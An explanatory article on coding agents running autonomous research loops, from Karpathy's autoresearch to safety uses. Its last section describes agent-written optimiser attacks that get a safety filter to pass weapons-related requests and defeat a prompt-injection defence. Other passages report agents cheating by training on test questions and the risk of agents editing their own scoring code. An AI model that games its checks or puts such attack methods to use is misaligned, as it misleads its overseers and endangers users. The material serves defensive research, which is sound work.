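# Automating AI safety and security research with coding agents in autonomous loops

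## What an autonomous research loop is

An autonomous research loop is a cycle of experiments that a coding agent runs without a person approving each step. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs programs and acts on the output. In each cycle, the agent proposes a change to a method, writes the code, runs an experiment, reads a score and decides what to try next. The loop may run for days. Since early 2026, AI safety researchers, who work to keep AI systems from doing harm, have used such loops to write attacks on language models, to search for ways to detect misuse and to train failings such as deception out of models.

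One argument for using autonomous loops is that alignment research (the part of AI safety that tries to make models do what people intend) has far more promising directions than researchers to follow them, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Every hour that someone spends on a well-specified problem is an hour taken from vaguer and riskier ideas, which need human judgement most. A loop uses computing power to run experiments, and a laboratory can buy computing power much faster than it can train researchers. The agents in that paper cost about $22 an hour each, including experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports a language-model cost of roughly $4 per agent-hour, excluding the processors that ran the experiments, compared with the $150 an hour paid to human researchers. Researchers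 disagree about how much of safety research consists of questions that an experiment can settle.

### The parts of the loop

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made autonomous research loops popular in March 2026 with his program autoresearch. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) follows an analyst's description of the program and lists three basic components: one file that the agent may change, one number that it tries to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. A working loop also needs a record of past results and a rule for keeping or discarding changes, and a carefully designed one has a test that stays out of the agent's reach.

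The file the agent edits holds the method under study, usually a training script. The agent can change the method's hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before it runs, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the model. It can also rewrite the method itself. In safety work, the script often carries out post-training, which turns a pretrained language model that merely continues text into one that behaves as intended. Everything outside the file should be locked, because an agent with write access to the scoring program could raise its score by editing that program. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares two commercial agents on Quran recitation data. Each agent could edit only its own solution file and some helper files, while the scoring program, reference data and written instructions were read-only.

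The score is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, the existing or human-made method that the new one has to compete with. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a search for prediction models that are easy to interpret, entered the baselines' results in the agent's table before the loop began. Most loops then use a single number to decide which changes to keep. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) audited 21 systems in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* and found that 17 worked this way. They grant that this is good engineering, since it lets a loop keep improving its score unattended, but they worry that the harder an agent pushes on one number, the less that number tracks the several aims it was meant to represent.

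A fixed budget keeps the scores comparable. Chen and colleagues gave every method about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, so no method could score higher just by training longer. The whole run also has a limit. The Quran study stopped after 30 experiments or one hour, or earlier if about 15 experiments passed without improvement. Chen and colleagues allowed 48 hours.

A language model can take in only so much text at once and starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. The simplest remedy is to keep notes in a file. The agent in *Agentic-imodels* kept a table with each model's name, idea and results. Chen and colleagues started a new session for every experiment and used a memory file for continuity. They ran five agents in parallel, so they also added a shared forum and a leaderboard. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*,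 Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had their agent write down the motivation, exact change and budget before each run, and the result afterwards. Recording the motivation first also stops the agent from inventing one after seeing the result.

If a change improves the score, the agent usually keeps the edited file as the new starting point. Otherwise, it restores the old one. The Quran study added a tie-breaker that favours the simpler of two equally good solutions.

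The last element is the held-out test, which uses data or models that the researchers keep from the agent to check whether a gain is real. Without it, the final score will almost certainly overstate how well the method works. Chen and colleagues point out that their best result for a given problem was the highest of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of that many noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value. They never showed the agents the held-out benchmark and used the operating system to block access to its files.

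### One cycle, with invented numbers

Put together, the procedure looks like this. Steps 2 to 7 follow the loop of Safdar and Saadeldin closely.

1. Measure the baseline and enter its score in the log as the current best.
2. Read the log.
3. Propose one change and write down the reason for it.
4. Edit the permitted file.
5. Run the experiment within its fixed budget.
6. Read the score and add it to the log.
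7. If the score beats the current best, keep the change. Otherwise restore the old file.
8. Return to step 2 until the total budget runs out or the scores stop rising.
9. Run the held-out test on the best version.

Suppose a team wants a small chat model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, for instance by presenting the request as role-play. The team collects 500 jailbreaks and defines the score as the share that the model refuses. The original model refuses 300, so the baseline is 60%. A model that refused every request would score 100% but be useless. Raising the score in a way that does not serve its purpose is called reward hacking. To prevent this form of it, the team also requires the model to answer at least 70% of a set of ordinary questions correctly. The original model answers 72% of them correctly.

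After eleven experiments, the best version refuses 74% of the jailbreaks. The agent reads in the log that experiment 9, which doubled the learning rate, reached 81% but was disqualified because the model answered only 64% of the ordinary questions. The agent writes that training only on refusals may teach the model to refuse in general, so for experiment 12 it adds 400 harmless questions with normal answers to the 2,000 refusal examples. Thirty minutes later, the new version refuses 395 of the 500 jailbreaks, or 79%, and answers 71% of the ordinary questions, so the agent keeps the change. In experiment 13 it reorders the training data, but the new version refuses only 78% of the jailbreaks, so the agent restores the file.

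That last decision may well have been wrong. With 500 prompts, a measured rate near 79% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. Over a hundred experiments, the rule will discard some good changes and keep some that did nothing.

Two days later, the best version refuses 91%. The team then tests both models on 200 jailbreaks of a kind not used in the loop. The original model refuses 58% of these and the new one 76%. The method works, but the gain is 18 points, compared with 31 in the loop. By changing only the prompts and the scoring, the team could run the same procedure against prompt injection, an attack in which the hostile instruction is inside a document, web page or tool output that the model is processing.

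### Why loops lean towards incremental research

Step 7, the keep-or-discard rule, affects what kind of research the loop produces, because it discards any change that does harm on its own, even one that would help in combination with a second change. Safdar and Saadeldin observed this over ten weeks and roughly a hundred experiments, in which one agent redesigned an image-recognition network. They attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe steps to the rule, which amounts to greedy hill-climbing, a search that accepts only improvements and stops when no single next step is an improvement. They attribute the rest to the agent's caution after bold attempts had failed and to the influence of papers it already knew. One early idea accounted for about 80% of the accuracy gain on their first main benchmark.

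This kind of work is incremental research, which improves known methods on an agreed measure, mostly by recombining and tuning them. Much useful safety work is incremental in this sense, and some of the loop's bias towards it may be fixable. In the same run, progress resumed after a long plateau when the researchers gave the agent access to the literature. They changed other things at the same time, though, and it's impossible to tell from one run of one agent which change mattered. Their proposals, such as reserving part of the budget for bold attempts, are still hypotheses.

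It is generally hard to tell how much of a loop's behaviour comes from the model and how much from the scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and workflow. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that the structure of purpose-built research frameworks can make agents more reliable but also obscures what the agent itself contributed. More structure does not always help. In development runs, Wen and colleagues found that agents given a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents without one, because the agents without one checked a doubtful assumption with a small test before running a full experiment. They did not check this result at full scale.

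### What people still do

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) counts a system as autonomous if the system, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. A loop can meet this modest standard even if people choose the problem, build the score, set the permissions and judge the result.

The choice of problem shapes the research more than it might seem to. Safdar and Saadeldin published a nine-entry list of every intervention they made, and they say none was a tactical decision. To stop the agent from repeatedly checking the job queue, they told it to end its turn after submitting a job. They also gave it a menu of five example directions, which they class as an intervention that shaped the direction of the research. The agent's later hypotheses included adaptations of all five, which suggests it was not the sole source of its ideas.

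A loop needs broad permissions to run overnight. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a project that builds medical models from clinicians' requests, instructs its agent "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue", and the prompt in *Agentic-imodels* contains the same words. The usual safeguard is a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can change or delete any file inside. Wen and colleagues also removed the correct answers from the sandbox and did the scoring on a remote server.

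Most of the human effort may end up going into building the score. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. They call a task outcome-gradable if an automatic score can measure success at it, and they say most of today's alignment research is not outcome-gradable.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, are those where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria. Some of these are harmless, since anybody can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if nobody can write down the rule. The fuzzy tasks that matter for delegation are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.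 Alignment has many of them because nobody can safely measure whether a powerful model would act against people's intentions once deployed. Researchers measure stand-ins for this and then argue about what the stand-ins imply. In the early stages of automation, Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep judging for themselves whether a result holds beyond the experiment, whether a better score reflects a better model, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient.

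Chen and colleagues cite this analysis in support of their own project. They say that they use an objective benchmark to test fixes for the failures they study, so a fallible human judge cannot mistakenly approve a fix that doesn't work. This is a fair point, but people chose the benchmarks, and deciding whether a benchmark for deception measures the kind of deception worth worrying about is also a fuzzy task.

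### Where the idea came from

Automation of machine-learning research is older than language models. In the 2010s, researchers in a field called AutoML built search algorithms that tried out hyperparameters or network designs from a space fixed in advance. When autoresearch appeared, some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. Kahn reports his reply that a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments is far more powerful. Plans to automate safety research in particular go back at least to July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to that date, over four years. This plan was much broader than a loop that improves one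 number in one file. Leike said on the AXRP podcast, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team would first train the automated researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, with mid-2027 as the target.

The direct forerunners, FunSearch in 2024 and its successor AlphaEvolve in 2025, searched for programs by having a language model propose code inside a larger search procedure. The unattended loop spread quickly from March 2026. Wang and colleagues list versions of Karpathy's template for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and others that extend it beyond model training. Safety researchers were early users of automated agents. On 11 March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that, with minimal human intervention, trains away failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A month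 later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which Leike co-authored, introduced the work of Wen and colleagues to a wider public under a name very close to OpenAI's 2023 phrase.

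## Tuning the training code of language models

Karpathy's autoresearch, the template for many of these loops, tunes the training code of a small language model so that it learns faster. It isn't safety research, but it is a good test of what loops can do because its score is about as clear as scores in machine learning get. An agent that only adjusts known settings here is unlikely to be more inventive where the score is vaguer.

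In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), the agent edits `train.py`, which contains the model, the training loop and the algorithm that updates the model's weights. The agent must not edit `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and computes the score. The person writes `program.md`, a page of instructions in plain English. Karpathy's idea is that researchers edit these instructions instead of the Python code, looking for the wording that produces the fastest progress.

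Each experiment trains a model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, so the agent runs about twelve an hour, or a hundred in a night. Because the limit is on time rather than training steps, a bigger model takes fewer steps, though it may learn more from each one. The agent can test which effect is larger. Karpathy acknowledges that the loop finds the best model for one particular machine, and that scores from different machines are not comparable. In the Hacker News discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), a reader raised another problem, that a change might help a model improve faster in the first five minutes but then leave it stuck at a level that a slower method would have passed.

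### Bits per byte

The score is validation bits per byte, and lower is better. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that does come next had probability p, the model's loss on it is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 1/256 costs 8. The scoring program adds up the loss over validation text, which the model never trained on, and divides by the length of that text in bytes:

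bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here B is the number of bytes and tᵢ is the i-th token. In English text a byte is usually one character. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would score 8, and Karpathy's starting script scores just under 1.

Dividing the loss by bytes rather than tokens makes models with different vocabularies comparable. Suppose one model treats "research" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/256, while another splits it into "re" and "search" and gives each piece a probability of 1/16. The second model's loss per token is 4 bits instead of 8, but only because it splits the word in two. Both models have a total loss of 8 bits on the word's 8 bytes, so both score 1 bit per byte.

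The score measures how well a model predicts text, not how useful its answers are. The agent also sees the score after every experiment, so the score is not a held-out test. The best check on Karpathy's results is therefore whether the changes also help a larger model on a different test.

### Twenty changes out of seven hundred

In March 2026, Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on a 12-layer model. *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026) reports that it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, whose benefits added up. Karpathy then applied those 20 or so changes to a 24-layer model from *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), his project for training small chat models cheaply.

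In nanochat's public contest, the *Leaderboard* records how long eight H100 processors need to train a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on CORE, a combined score from 22 evaluations. OpenAI's training run for GPT-2 took 168 hours and cost about $43,000. The agent's changes cut the contest record by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours, and Karpathy credits every improvement in that entry to the agent in his notes.

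The gain looks real, although CORE is noisy. Seven identical runs of the previous recipe scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three of them fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. Karpathy ran the new recipe five times and got an average of 0.2690. That margin over GPT-2 left room to cut the training time further, but he stopped because bits per byte, the steadier measure, was only just better than in the previous record (0.71808 against 0.71854).

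In the weeks before, people had also cut the time on the same leaderboard. Switching to lower-precision arithmetic saved 4%, and doubling the batch size, the amount of text per training step, saved another 5%. A contributor then found a better dataset, which cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. So the agent's 20 changes together saved more than either of the first two human steps, but much less than the new dataset. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent couldn't have swapped the dataset, because the data preparation is in the locked file. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, classes autoresearch as anecdotal evidence about how much agents speed up AI research. It finds public contests like this useful because they allow comparison with human progress over time.

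Many of the 20 changes corrected oversights in code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that the agent noticed one set of weights, the value embeddings, had no regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small). According to gu-log, it also found that a normalisation step in the attention layers lacked a multiplier. These fixes were useful, but they were hardly new ideas about how to train language models.

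Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that many of the changes seemed to be tuning of existing hyperparameters, though the agent had also tried, for instance, to replace the network's non-linearity. He found the models "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended, and he attributed the lack of novel research half to the models' ability and half to the skill of the people instructing them. Another user pointed out that the last improvement on Karpathy's published chart came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. A seed only fixes the random choices at the start of training, so the loop had kept a change that helped by luck. The same seed brought no gain in a later overnight run.

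Better instructions changed what the agent tried. In a second round, Karpathy told it to draw ideas from modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model quickly. The record fell from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Most of the changes were again tuning, but some were new architecture, including a "smear gate" and a "backout" skip connection. Karpathy stressed in a comment in hopechong's thread that these were new code, not just hyperparameters. However, they apparently came from modded-nanogpt. The company Prime Intellect got similar results when it ran agents on one track of this kind of contest and logged about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at sweeping through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Claude Opus kept leaving the loop, while OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend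 hours on the same few hyperparameters.

More hardware makes the loop faster but not necessarily more efficient. The experiment discussed in hopechong's thread gave the agent 16 processors, so it could run a dozen experiments at once and see how changes interact. With a single processor, it had tried one change at a time. One commenter calculated that the cluster reached the same result in an eighth of the time, which means it used twice as much computing. In principle, an agent that sees each result before choosing the next experiment should need fewer experiments, so the agent probably made little use of what it learned between them.

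It is uncertain how far these results carry over to large models. Kahn notes that the agent worked with 630 lines of code, whereas the training code of a frontier model is orders of magnitude longer. Karpathy answered that scaling up is "just engineering". He also claimed that an agent swarm can improve any metric that can be evaluated reasonably efficiently, and this claim is why autoresearch interests safety researchers. Readers who work on hyperparameters raised the more immediate objection that, if most of the kept changes are new values for old settings, an ordinary search algorithm might have found them sooner.

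### Classical optimisers on the same task

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine search methods on the autoresearch task, in which each experiment trains a model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes. Each method ran three times with different random seeds, with 24 hours of training time per run. The 24 hours excluded the time that language models spent thinking, which favours the agents.

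Most of the methods searched a fixed space of 14 settings, which a script collected from Karpathy's code. These included the number of layers, the width, two batch sizes, four learning rates and the attention pattern. The researchers set the permitted ranges by hand. If a model ran out of memory and crashed, the method received a score of 100, far worse than any real result, so that it would learn to avoid that region.

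Four of the nine methods tune hyperparameters without a language model. These classical methods are random search and three optimisers, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC. TPE divides the settings tried so far into a good group and the rest, estimates how densely each group covers the space, and next tries a point that is much more typical of the good group than of the rest. CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the settings, with a centre, a step size that sets how widely to search, and a covariance matrix that records which hyperparameters should change together. It draws candidates from the distribution, scores them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. SMAC fits a model that predicts scores from settings and uses it to choose what to test next.

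The methods used language models in different ways. In LLAMBO, an older method, the model predicts how candidate settings will score. One version of Karpathy's agent could only suggest values for the 14 settings, while another could rewrite the whole training script. Unless the table lists another model, the language model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The table shows the average of the best scores from the three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

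| Method | What it may change | Bits per byte | Out-of-memory crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | all the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
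| Agent | all the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Within the fixed space, the classical optimisers easily beat the language models. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this mainly to memory crashes. LLAMBO was given the full list of past experiments, including the crashes, and still crashed nearly as often as random search, whereas TPE and CMA-ES learned which regions were safe. Language models apparently don't reliably infer this from a log of several hundred rows of numbers.

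That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with 14 settings almost never crashed and still came last. All methods started from about 0.991, so it barely improved in 24 hours. It seems to have searched too narrowly, since its average move from one experiment to the next was about a seventh the size of TPE's. It stayed in a small region near the starting values, which fits Karpathy's remark about cagy models. Unlike LLAMBO, which lost experiments to crashes, it wasted them on configurations close to ones it had already tried.

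Letting the agent edit the code helped a lot. With the 27-billion-parameter model, the score improved from 0.9904 to 0.9814, although the classical optimisers reached an equally good score about four times faster. Code editing depends much more on the strength of the model. A 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen made no progress, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite between 87% and 94% of experiments failed, mostly because the new code crashed. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770.

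Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing narrows the gap to the best classical method without closing it. That conclusion is too strong for Opus 4.6, which trails TPE by 0.0002. With three runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0019, so the results don't show which is better. The study also tested a weak form of coding agent, with no tools and no access to the literature. The agent received the current best script and the history in one prompt and returned a complete new script, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode. An agent that can run a quick test before starting a five-minute training run might do better.

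On the other hand, the result casts some doubt on the idea that freedom to write code makes these loops powerful. The agent with Opus 4.6 could change anything, yet it only matched a 2011 algorithm that adjusted 14 numbers. Karpathy had already chosen a sensible architecture and named the settings worth adjusting, and that human work may have contributed most of the value.

### Why the hybrid did best

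Centaur, the method at the top of the table, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every experiment. In 30% of the experiments, the language model receives that proposal and may override it, which it nearly always does. The model also receives CMA-ES's centre, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations and the last 20 results. CMA-ES learns from every result, including those from configurations the language model chose.

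In one experiment, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory, raised one of the learning rates, and rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. These changes gave a new best score for that run. The language model could use the fact that short-range attention saves memory, which an optimiser that works only with numbers would need many experiments to learn. CMA-ES keeps track of hundreds of results so that the language model doesn't have to.

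The optimiser has to choose most of the experiments. When Ferreira and colleagues let the 27-billion-parameter model choose 80% of them, the score was 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. Even at 30%, the language model's experiments were not especially productive. In the one run that the paper breaks down, they made up 32% of the experiments and 25% of the improvements. The clearer benefit is consistency between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 for Centaur compared with 0.0036 for CMA-ES, perhaps because the language model returns an unlucky run to sensible values.

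Centaur's lead over TPE is tiny with Qwen and more convincing with Opus 4.6, where it is slightly more than twice its standard error. Still, these are three runs on one task, and the best run of plain CMA-ES reached 0.9741, about the same as Centaur's average with Opus. Nobody in the study tried the obvious next combination, using a classical optimiser to tune the hyperparameters and a coding agent to edit the code.

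### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) makes the strongest opposing claim, that its agents carried out genuine architecture search. Two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days designing models that detect collisions in dashcam video, and the system completed 10,469 experiments. As evidence, Li reports that the choice of architecture explains 94% of the variance in the scores and hyperparameters only 6%.

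The 94% comes from an analysis of variance. Li grouped 838 experiments by architecture, the combination of a backbone (a pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers) and an encoder (the part that relates the frames to each other over time). The statistic, η², is the variation in scores between the groups divided by the total variation. It is high when scores differ much more between architectures than within them.

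This result reflects the task more than the agents. If some backbones perform very badly on video, architecture will explain most of the variance however the configurations are chosen. In Li's check on a second dataset, architecture explained 75% of the variance across 31 configurations, which were sampled at random without a language model. Li presents this as confirmation, but a statistic that is also high for random search can't show that an agent searched more cleverly.

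The 94% also depends on which architectures the agents tried most often. When Li took ten experiments from each group, the share fell to 50%. Among experiments with the winning backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. So the architectural discovery was largely a single decision to use a backbone pretrained on video instead of still images. The agents took about ten days to propose it.

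The agents also chose from listed options, filling in a structured configuration file from Li's search space of six backbones, five encoders and four ways of pooling the results. A classical optimiser can search a list of categories too. The agents went beyond the listed options at least once, when they proposed joining three backbones together, and the best of more than 50 such variants came tenth overall.

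Software bugs make the results harder to interpret. The system scored 8,730 experiments on a contaminated test set, and for most of the campaign it silently ignored the agents' choices of loss function and pooling. The agents kept proposing values for these settings because they wrote specifications and could not check whether the code followed them, so people had to find the bugs. The best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245 (1 is perfect) over the three days of repairs, and Li acknowledges that bug fixes drove most of the improvement over the whole campaign.

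The comparison with other search methods is also weak, and it covers only the period after the repairs. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached 0.985 and a random search from scratch had reached 0.965. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's best reported result of 0.9245. But the agents had already settled on the right backbone earlier in the campaign, while the random search started from nothing. Li let TPE pick only from configurations that the agents had already generated, and on that pool both TPE and random picking found good models sooner than the agents had.

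The agents still chose a sensible backbone, and general knowledge about video models probably helped them. This doesn't contradict Ferreira and colleagues, whose 14 settings left much less room for such knowledge. The two studies also used their classical methods for such different purposes that their conclusions are hardly comparable.

### Post-training without a starting recipe

In autoresearch, the agent starts from a script that already works well. PostTrainBench (Rank et al., 2026) provides no such script and tests agents on post-training, the stage at which most of the safety loops operate. The agent receives a small base model, a target benchmark in an area such as mathematics, coding or health advice, and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It has to find or write the training data, choose a method and run the training by itself, and it may search the web. Its score is the finished model's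 performance on the target benchmark.

Rank and colleagues compared the results with the instruction-tuned versions that the models' developers had released. In their March 2026 paper, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the developers' versions. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The comparison was also unequal even in March, because the developers had vastly more computing power and data but had to produce an assistant that was good at everything, while the agent had to do well on only one benchmark. This narrower goal sometimes let an agent beat the developers' version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scores 67%. Some agents also cheated, for instance by training on the test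 questions.

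## Writing attack algorithms against language models

Attacks on language models suit a research loop because a program can check whether the model gave the output the attacker wanted. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) kept the autoresearch template but replaced the training script with an attack algorithm. In both experiments, the agent wrote algorithms that outperformed every published one in the comparison. People who build defences need strong attacks because testing a defence only against weak ones makes it look safer than it is.

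AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, had already tested whether agents could break defences by themselves. It contains 75 defences for image classifiers, and the agent has to alter images so that the defended classifier mislabels them. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the best agents succeeded on 75% of the defences written in the style of security exercises but on only 21% of the real-world ones. An agent in AutoAdvExBench produces altered images for one defence, whereas the agents in *Claudini* write general algorithms that anybody can run on other models. People also gave the *Claudini* agents a library of 33 working attacks and a scoring program to start with.

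### How the attacks work

These attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker has a copy of the model and can use its internal calculations. The attacker picks an output, and a program called an optimiser searches for a short piece of text, the suffix, that makes the model produce this output when the attacker adds it to a prompt. The optimiser scores each suffix by the model's loss on the chosen output, which is lower when that output is more probable. Autoresearch lowers the same kind of loss by changing the model, whereas these attacks change only the suffix.

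The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG starts with a suffix of arbitrary tokens and uses the gradient, calculated backward through the model, to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss at each position. It tries a batch of these replacements, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats. More than 30 later methods build on GCG. Other attacks in the library use a weighted mixture of tokens at each position during the search and choose single tokens at the end, and a few don't use gradients.

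The agent in *Claudini* writes the optimiser that generates suffixes, rather than the suffixes themselves. In other attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, a language model writes the attack prompts itself, using persuasion in ordinary language. An optimiser has the advantage that researchers can run it on a new model or query without involving the agent again.

Most runs used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In each cycle, the agent wrote a new optimiser and tested it on a computing cluster. Every new method went into the library, so the agent could build on its own work as well as the published attacks. People could step in if the agent cheated or got stuck.

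Autoresearch limits each experiment by time, but *Claudini* limits the number of arithmetic operations. For a model with N parameters, the forward pass takes about 2N operations per token, and the backward pass, which computes gradients, takes another 4N. An attack that never uses gradients can therefore test about three times as many suffixes within the same limit as one that runs both passes every time. The limit doesn't include the agent's own computation.

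### Getting past a safety filter

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that filters another model's inputs or outputs. It reads a safety policy and a message, reasons about them, and classifies the message as safe or unsafe. The attacker wants it to skip the reasoning and classify a harmful request as safe.

The agent developed its methods on a single harmful query and a small computing budget, which let it try ideas quickly. Panfilov and colleagues then tested the methods on 40 held-out queries about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with 300 times the budget per attack. They ran the loop twice, for 100 iterations each, and the second agent could not see what the first had found.

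| Method | Loss on the training query | Loss on held-out queries | Success on held-out queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method from the second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Best method from the first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| I-GCG, the best published method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |

Oddly, the first column shows that the published methods beat both of the agent's winners on training-query loss, the score the agent was supposed to lower. Panfilov and colleagues tested every method from the loop on the held-out queries and reported the one from each run with the highest success rate. If they had chosen by lowest training loss instead, they might well have ended up with a worse attack. The loop supplied a large and varied set of candidates, and the researchers used the held-out test to select the good ones.

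That is a reasonable way to find a strong attack, but it makes the final figures somewhat too high, because the same 40 queries were used to choose the winner and measure it. A success rate of 80% is 32 queries out of 40, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The figure for the best of the 33 published methods is also too high for this reason, but by less. Without correcting for this, the lead over I-GCG is more than three standard errors, and the held-out loss is four times lower. The whole lead is unlikely to be luck, but a fresh set of queries would probably show a smaller one.

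Panfilov and colleagues also simplified some of the published methods before comparing them. Nine of the 33 had components made for jailbreaking, such as a penalty on refusals or a second model that judges the answers. The researchers removed most of these so that all the methods did the same optimisation task, and they warn that a method that ranks poorly under these conditions isn't necessarily weak. The comparison is therefore between optimisers, and some of the original attacks might do better in the situations they were designed for.

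Success here means only that the filter let the query through. The attacker would still need the model behind the filter to answer, and that model has its own safety training.

### Why the figures changed

In the first version of *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues reported quite different figures, with a success rate of 40% for the agent's best method against the safeguard model and at most 10% for existing methods. One entry for the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still has that version's abstract, while a second entry has the revised figures.

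| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard model, agent's best method | 40% | 80% |
| Safeguard model, best existing method | at most 10% | 47.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, agent's best method | 100% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, best existing method | 56% | 82% |

The second independent run accounts for little of this, because the success rate of the first run's best method also rose, from 40% to 75%. An appendix to the latest version still lists the old 40%. The algorithm itself didn't change, so the test must have become easier for attackers, which also helped the published methods. The cause may be a larger computing budget for each attack, but this is a guess, since Panfilov and colleagues don't explain the revision.

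The agent's advantage on the safeguard model is about as large in percentage points as in the first version (32.5 now, at least 30 then), but as a ratio it has shrunk from at least four to less than two. On Meta-SecAlign, the advantage has fallen from 44 points to 18, though part of that drop was unavoidable because the agent's method couldn't go above 100%. The claim that agents beat the published attacks still holds in the revised version, but quoting the first version makes existing attacks look much weaker than they are.

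### From random tokens to prompt injection

In the second experiment, the agent never saw the model its attacks would finally be tested on. It had to find suffixes that made ordinary open models produce random sequences of ten tokens. Forcing a model to produce random tokens is useless as an attack, but it is a good exercise for an optimiser because a random sequence has no meaning for a method to exploit. With real jailbreak targets, an attack might succeed through some peculiarity of the wording.

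The run had 100 experiments, each scored on five random sequences. The agent worked on Qwen-2.5-7B for the first 19, on Llama-2-7B for the next 44 and on Gemma-7B for the rest. The agent chose the methods, but people partly steered the search by switching the model whenever progress stalled, to encourage methods that work on more than one model.

Panfilov and colleagues then tested attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. Each of the 50 held-out tasks combined an instruction with a document from an untrusted source. The attacker controlled a suffix in the document and tried to make the model print one fixed word. The agent's best method succeeded on every task. The best baseline, a published method tuned with the classical optimiser Optuna, succeeded on 82%. Both methods had been tuned on random sequences rather than on SecAlign.

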